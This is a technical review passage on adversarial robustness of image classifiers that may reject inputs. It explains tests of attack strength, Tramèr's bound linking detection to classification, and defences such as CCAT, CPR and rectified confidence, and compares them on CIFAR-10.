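HCMOA showed that the older attack was weak by beating it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, developed a way to expose a weak attack without first inventing a better one. They modify the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then check whether the attack finds it. For a classifier without a reject option, the test works like this:

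1. Around a clean image, draw random points well inside the budget and random points at its edge.
2. Remove the network's last layer and compute the features that the remaining layers produce for all these points.
3. Train a new last layer that labels the clean image and the inner points 0 and the edge points 1. Skip the image if the new layer can't separate them perfectly.
4. Run the attack on this two-class network. Every edge point from step 1 is an adversarial example, so a strong enough attack should find one.
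5. Try about as many random perturbations as the attack had steps. If random guessing also succeeds, the test is too easy.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied their tests to 13 published defences, and the original attacks on 11 of them failed the tests. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two with stronger attacks.

Defences that reject inputs need two versions of the test. In the regular test, the experimenter redraws each edge point until the detector accepts it, so the planted examples get past both the classifier and the detector. But the detector may rarely reject anything in the new two-class problem, so an attack that ignores the detector could still pass. The inverted test prevents this by reversing the detector's decision. The experimenter plants edge points that the detector rejects, and the attack has to find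 a mislabelled point that the detector would reject. An attack that passes only one of the two tests probably doesn't account for the detector.

These tests would need some adaptation for CCAT. CCAT's confidence comes from the same last layer that the test replaces, so the experimenter would have to keep the old layer to decide on rejection and add a new one for the label. The random edge points are a more serious problem because they look like noise, and CCAT rejected every test image with Gaussian noise in the 2020 experiments. In the regular test, the experimenter might therefore draw points for a long time without finding one that CCAT accepts. In the inverted test, almost any random point would be rejected, so random guessing would do well and the experimenter would learn little about the attack.

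Edge points with smoother patterns, such as a small brightness shift across the whole image, would be better for the regular test if CCAT accepts them. One could also plant the accepted errors that HCMOA has already found, which would help test new attacks but not HCMOA itself. HCMOA needs such a test too, because AutoAttack alone broke some SVHN images. Passing would not prove that HCMOA finds every confident error, since Zimmermann and colleagues present their tests as necessary but not sufficient for a good attack.

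## What rejection can gain, and other rules for rejecting

CCAT's weak results on colour images could come from its uniform training target or from rejection itself. The gain from any rejection rule has a theoretical limit, and tests of other rules on similar networks suggest that the uniform target is the larger problem.

### Rejecting at a budget, classifying at half of it

Early detectors of adversarial inputs performed poorly, even though noticing tampering sounds easier than labeling a tampered image correctly. Carlini and Wagner examined ten of them in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and concluded that detection is much harder than researchers had thought. Many of the methods failed even when the attacker knew nothing about them.

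Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two tasks are closely linked. Suppose a classifier $g$ may reject inputs. Call it robust on an image at budget $\epsilon$ if it accepts and correctly labels the clean version and never accepts a perturbed version with a wrong label. Then one can build a classifier $h$ that always answers and is robust on the same images at budget $\epsilon/2$. Given an input $\hat{x}$, $h$ works as follows:

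1. Run $g$ on $\hat{x}$. If $g$ accepts, return its label.
2. If $g$ rejects, search all points within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that $g$ accepts, and return the label of that point.
3. If there is no such point, guess.

To see why this works, take a clean image $x$ on which $g$ is robust at $\epsilon$, and let an attacker move it by at most $\epsilon/2$ to $\hat{x}$. If $g$ accepts $\hat{x}$, the label is correct, because $\hat{x}$ is well within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If $g$ rejects $\hat{x}$, the search in step 2 cannot come up empty, since $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ and $g$ accepts it. The search might find some other accepted point $x'$ first. By the triangle inequality,

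$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon,$$

so $g$ gives $x'$ the correct label too.

Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one.

Tramèr uses the construction to check whether a claim about rejection is plausible. It isn't a practical defence, because step 2 has to search a ball in thousands of dimensions, and nobody knows how to do that reliably for a neural network. The construction needs no extra training data, and he argues that robust classifiers lack data more than computing power. On CIFAR-10, for example, adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images. If a claim about rejection implies a classifier far better than any known one, the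 most likely explanation is that the claim was tested with a weak attack. He concedes that nobody has ruled out large gains from unlimited computation at test time.

He applied the check to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier well beyond the state of the art. One paper claimed 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $L_2$ budget of 2.9. This implies 75% robust accuracy without rejection at a budget of 1.45, where the best classifier reached 30%. Most of these papers had tested only against fixed attacks that ignored the detector.

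### Checking CCAT's result on SVHN

CCAT was not one of the 14, but the check works for it too. Stutz and colleagues reported a thresholded robust error of 29.0% on SVHN under $L_2$ attacks with a budget of 2, compared with 99.4% for AT-50%. Tramèr's theorem uses robust accuracy with detection, so the figure needs converting:

1. Thresholded robust error divides the number of images with an accepted wrong perturbation by the number with any accepted perturbation. The divisor can't exceed the total number of images, so at most 29.0% of all images have an accepted wrong perturbation.
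2. Rejected clean images also count as errors. Stutz and colleagues set the threshold so that CCAT may reject up to 1% of the clean images it would have labelled correctly. Its clean error of 2.9% without rejection and 2.1% with it implies that it rejects roughly another 0.8% that it would have mislabelled.
3. The robust error with detection is therefore at most about 31%, and the robust accuracy is at least 69%.

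If this were right, there would be an inefficient classifier with 69% robust accuracy on SVHN at an $L_2$ budget of 1. Tramèr gives no SVHN figure for comparison. On CIFAR-10, the best classifier he used reached 66% at a budget of 0.85 and 36% at 1.35, which suggests about 57% at a budget of 1. Adversarial training without rejection scored about the same on both datasets in Chen and colleagues' 2023 tests, so the two seem about equally hard for robust classifiers. A 69% result from a small network should therefore have prompted stronger attacks, though the comparison across datasets is too loose to refute it.

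The 2020 paper's own results do refute it. On SVHN, CCAT's error was 39.1% under the $L_\infty$ attacks seen in training, and every perturbation within that $L_\infty$ budget is also within the $L_2$ budget. So at least 38% of the images have a perturbation within the $L_2$ budget that the classifier accepts and misclassifies, and robust accuracy for that budget can't be above 62%. The $L_2$ attacks missed errors that the $L_\infty$ attacks had found on the same network.

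CCAT's CIFAR-10 result passes Tramèr's check. Its thresholded error of 52.2% under the same $L_2$ budget corresponds to a robust accuracy of at most about 50%, below the roughly 57% that the best classifier would reach at half the budget. But HCMOA's adversarial examples put the limit for retrained networks at 27.7%, so a claim can pass the check and still be far too high.

### Rejecting near the decision boundary

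Tramèr also proved the converse. If a classifier is robust at $\epsilon/2$, making it reject every input within $\epsilon/2$ of a point it labels differently gives a classifier that is robust with rejection at $\epsilon$, on at least as many images.

In 2021, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data had a robust accuracy of about 79% at 4/255. With an exact search, the construction would turn it into a classifier with rejection that scores about 79% at 8/255. Pang and colleagues note that it was then hard to exceed 67% at that budget without rejection, even with extra data. But the new classifier would accept and correctly label only about 79% of clean images, because it would reject every clean image near a boundary.

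Certified defences come with a proof that no perturbation within the budget can succeed, so weak attacks can't inflate their scores. Tramèr found that their results closely match the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier without rejection reached 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified classifier with rejection reached 37% at 8/255. When both budgets were doubled, the results were 33% without rejection at 8/255 and 32% with rejection at 16/255.

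Chen and colleagues generalized the converse by letting the width of the rejected band vary. Let $f^*$ be any classifier that always answers, and choose a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1. Their classifier $f_\delta$ rejects an input if $f^*$ gives a different label to some point within $\delta\epsilon$ of it, and otherwise returns the label from $f^*$. To account for the cost of rejection, they count a rejected perturbation as an error if its size is at most $\alpha\epsilon$, and they count accepted wrong answers as errors anywhere within $\epsilon$. Their Theorem 1 states that the robust error of $f_\delta$ is then no higher than the ordinary robust error of $f^*$ at the budget

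$$\epsilon' = \max\{(\alpha + \delta)\,\epsilon,\; (1-\delta)\,\epsilon\}.$$

Each term covers one way for $f_\delta$ to fail:

- Suppose $f_\delta$ accepts a wrong answer at a point $x''$ at distance $\epsilon$ from the clean image. Then $f^*$ gives the same wrong label to every point within $\delta\epsilon$ of $x''$. Moving back from $x''$ towards the clean image by $\delta\epsilon$ leads to a point at distance $(1-\delta)\epsilon$ that $f^*$ also gets wrong.
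- Suppose $f_\delta$ rejects a perturbation of size $\alpha\epsilon$. Then two points with different labels lie within $\delta\epsilon$ of each other, and at least one of the labels is wrong. So $f^*$ makes a mistake within $(\alpha+\delta)\epsilon$ of the clean image.

Chen and colleagues state the theorem for two classes, but this argument works for any number. Tramèr's converse is the special case where $\alpha = 0$ and $\delta = 1/2$.

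As an example, they suppose that $f^*$ labels every clean image correctly and that every image is at least three quarters of the budget from the decision boundary. Without rejection, an attacker can push an image across the boundary if it is less than the full budget away. With $\delta = 1/4$, the attacker never gets a wrong answer accepted. For instance, an image that starts $0.8\epsilon$ from the boundary can get at most $0.2\epsilon$ past it, which is still inside the rejected band. If the attacker moves that image only half the budget, it is still $0.3\epsilon$ from the boundary, and $f_\delta$ accepts it with the correct label.

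Rejection helps most if many images are between $(1-\delta)\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ from the boundary. It can't help with images closer than that, and it lowers clean accuracy if many clean images are inside the rejection band.

### Consistent prediction-based rejection

Chen and colleagues turned this construction into a practical defence, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR). It replaces the exact search with a short attack on the input it has received:

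1. Record the label that the base classifier gives the input.
2. Run PGD from the input within a small radius, raising the loss for that label.
3. If the label at the end point is different, reject the input. Otherwise return the recorded label.

The base classifier can be any network, and Chen and colleagues used ones trained with ordinary adversarial training or TRADES. They chose a radius of 0.1 with 20 PGD steps for MNIST, and 0.0055 with 10 steps for SVHN and CIFAR-10. With these radii, CPR rejected about 1% of correctly classified clean images on MNIST and 5% on the other two. Each CPR prediction on CIFAR-10 takes ten forward and backward passes plus two more forward passes, while CCAT needs one forward pass.

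The radius explains much of CPR's performance. According to Theorem 1, an exact version of CPR would be as robust at budget $\epsilon$ as its base classifier is at $\epsilon$ minus the radius. On MNIST, the radius is 0.1 and the larger budget is 0.4, so the base classifier would have to withstand 0.3, the budget used in training. CPR on an adversarially trained network reached 90.4% robust accuracy at this larger budget, compared with 75.5% for CCAT and 0.0% for the same kind of network with a confidence threshold. On colour images, the radius is only 1.4 brightness steps, so at a budget of 16 steps the base classifier would have to withstand 14.6, far more than the 8 it was trained on. A larger radius would help, but it would also reject more clean images.

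CPR is also robust on every image where its base classifier is robust, whatever the attack. Suppose the base classifier gives the correct label to a clean image and to every perturbed version within the budget. CPR then accepts the clean image, because the short attack it runs stays within the budget and can't change the label. Any perturbed version that CPR accepts also gets the correct label. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CPR on a TRADES network scored 57.1%, and TRADES without rejection scored 48.7% under AutoAttack. An attack designed to get past the rejection rule could therefore remove at most the 8.4 points that CPR added. CCAT could lose almost all of its robustness on CIFAR-10 to such an attack, because that robustness depends on the threshold.

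An attack on CPR has to find an image that the classifier gets wrong and that keeps its wrong label during the short PGD run. Write $T(z)$ for the end point of that run from $z$. For each wrong class $j$, Chen and colleagues maximised

$$\ln f_j(z) + \ln f_j(T(z)).$$

$T$ has no usable gradient, so the adaptive attack treated it on the backward pass as if it returned its input unchanged. On CIFAR-10 this attack was barely stronger than HCMOA, which ignores the consistency check (57.2% against 57.4% on the TRADES network). Either HCMOA already finds nearly all the errors or the approximate gradient carries little information about the check. An attacker might do better by searching for points where ten PGD steps fail to find a label change that a longer run would find.

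CPR rejects far fewer slightly perturbed images than CCAT. When rejections of perturbations up to a fifth of the seen budget count as errors, CPR's error rises by at most 0.4 percentage points on any dataset. Under larger perturbations, the result depends on the dataset. If every rejection within the seen budget counts as an error, CPR on a TRADES network scores at most 45.9% on CIFAR-10, only slightly less than TRADES without rejection. On MNIST, where CPR's radius is a third of the budget, it scores at most 0.4%.

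### Rectified confidence

Pang and colleagues want a classifier to reject its wrong answers, whether or not the image is perturbed. Adversarially trained networks label more than half of the perturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly, so rejecting every perturbed image would throw away many correct answers.

The ideal quantity for deciding which inputs to reject is the probability that the network gives to the true class, called true confidence. For a correct answer, it equals ordinary confidence. For a wrong answer with confidence 0.8, it is at most 0.2. So among answers with confidence above 0.5, true confidence is above 0.5 for every correct answer and below 0.5 for every wrong one.

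Under a ten-step PGD attack, an adversarially trained network labelled 53.6% of the perturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly. With a threshold set to reject at most 5% of correct answers, accuracy on accepted images rose to 57.2% using ordinary confidence and 88.8% using true confidence. True confidence is the probability the network assigns to the correct label, so a deployed classifier cannot compute it, but the gap between the two results shows how much a better rejection rule could gain without changing the classifier's labels.

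Pang and colleagues therefore train a small extra network to estimate it. This network uses the same internal features as the classifier and outputs a number $A(x)$ between 0 and 1. The rectified confidence is

$$R(x) = A(x) \cdot \max_k f_k(x),$$

and training pushes $R(x)$ towards the true confidence on adversarial examples. The ideal value of $A$ is 1 for a correct answer. For a wrong answer it is the probability of the true class divided by that of the predicted class.

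They prove that the method still separates right from wrong if $A$ is slightly off. Suppose that $A$ is within $\xi/2$ of its ideal value, with $\xi < 1$, and that the classifier rejects every input with a confidence $c$ of $1/(2-\xi)$ or less. For an accepted correct answer,

$$R \ge c\left(1 - \tfrac{\xi}{2}\right) > \tfrac{1}{2},$$

and for an accepted wrong answer, where the true class has a probability of at most $1-c$,

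$$R \le (1-c) + \tfrac{c\,\xi}{2} = 1 - c\left(1 - \tfrac{\xi}{2}\right) < \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

If $A$ is within 0.25 of the ideal value, for example, $\xi$ is 0.5 and the confidence threshold is two thirds.

The theorem assumes that $A$ is accurate at the point the attacker chooses, but an attacker can look for points where it isn't. Chen and colleagues did so by maximising $A(x) f_j(x)$ for each wrong class. Little of the potential gain from true confidence remained under this attack and AutoAttack. Rectified confidence had a robust accuracy of 48.8% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, slightly less than the 50.0% of plain adversarial training with a confidence threshold.

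Pang and colleagues object that CCAT calibrates the true class's probability but rejects on the largest one, and they say that their rectified confidence is compatible with CCAT. Combining the two methods would catch confident errors, but it would not recover the correct answers that CCAT already rejects. CCAT's target for the true class's probability falls towards 0.1 on perturbed images whether or not the network's answer is correct. Even a perfect estimate of that probability would therefore lead to the rejection of nearly all strongly perturbed images, including those the network labels correctly.

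### Learned rejection regions and abstain classes

A network can also learn directly when to reject. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) jointly learn a classifier and the region of inputs on which it should abstain, and Kato and colleagues (2020) use a similar method called ATRO. Pang and colleagues object that both methods ignore the network's confidence, which is already a fairly good guide.

Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021) add an extra "reject" class. Part of their loss takes the smaller of two penalties, one for failing to predict the correct label and one for failing to reject, so on a perturbed image the network can either classify correctly or reject. They designed the method for certified robustness, but Chen and colleagues retrained it with PGD instead. Their version hardly ever used the extra class. It rejected no clean MNIST or SVHN images and 2.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images, and its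 loss was the same to three decimals at every rejection cost they tried. Their test therefore provides little evidence about how a reject class performs when the network uses it.

### The rules compared on CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues tested the methods with ResNet-20 networks and attacks adapted to each rejection rule. They report total robust loss, which adds up accepted errors and the cost of rejections. When rejecting a perturbed image costs nothing, as in this table, it equals robust error with detection. The rows without rejection show ordinary robust error:

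| Method | Loss at 8/255 (seen) | Loss at 16/255 | Clean images accepted and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES with CPR | 0.429 | 0.781 | 78.0% |
| AT with CPR | 0.433 | 0.829 | 80.5% |
| TRADES with a confidence threshold | 0.500 | 0.849 | 78.3% |
| AT with a confidence threshold | 0.500 | 0.895 | 78.8% |
| Rectified confidence | 0.512 | 0.887 | 78.6% |
| TRADES without rejection | 0.513 | 0.848 | 82.1% |
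| AT without rejection | 0.524 | 0.892 | 84.8% |
| Reject class | 0.533 | 0.905 | 86.3% |
| CCAT | 0.723 | 0.912 | 84.7% |

CCAT is the outlier at the seen budget, with a loss of 0.723. A confidence threshold slightly lowers the loss of an adversarially trained network, from 0.524 to 0.500. CCAT uses the same rejection rule, so the rule can't be why it does worse than adversarial training. The main cause must be its training, which replaces the correct label with a nearly uniform target on perturbed images. CCAT's accuracy on clean images doesn't make up for the higher loss, because adversarial training without rejection is equally accurate on them.

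The table also shows that rejection has gained little so far. CPR lowers the loss by 8 to 9 percentage points at the seen budget, and the other rules lower it by less than 3. At 16/255, even the best method leaves 78% of images open to attack. The middle rows differ too little to rank those methods, since each figure comes from one training run and 1,000 test images.

Chen and colleagues both designed CPR and ran this comparison, so CPR's lead would be more convincing if another group had attacked it. They used more attacks against CPR than against any other method, and the lower limit from the base classifier holds no matter who runs the test. But CPR's advantage over a plain confidence threshold is only about 7 points at the seen budget, and a modestly better attack could remove it.

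### Defences from 2026

Recent work mostly combines several signals. *Learning to Verify* (2026) groups together two-headed networks, learned reject options and checks for agreement between models, and uses them to argue for detectors that don't depend on a single confidence estimate. It also requires detectors to recognise attacks they did not see in training, which was CCAT's original aim. CPR's results give some support to using a signal other than confidence, but the results for rectified confidence show that an extra signal helps only if the attacker can't fool it along with the classifier.

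*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) proposes evidential adversarial training for classifiers that may decline to answer. It compares the method with adversarial training, TRADES and four newer training methods on clean, attacked and naturally corrupted images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The baselines don't include CCAT, CPR or rectified confidence, so the results don't show whether the new method improves on them. The $L_2$ budget is 128/255, about a quarter of the budget in the 2020 tests of CCAT. The main test is AutoAttack, with PGD as a check. AutoAttack doesn't aim for high confidence, so it is a weak test of a rule that rejects uncertain answers. On CIFAR-10, the TRADES network with CPR had a robust accuracy of 61.5% under AutoAttack alone, about 4 points higher than under HCMOA.
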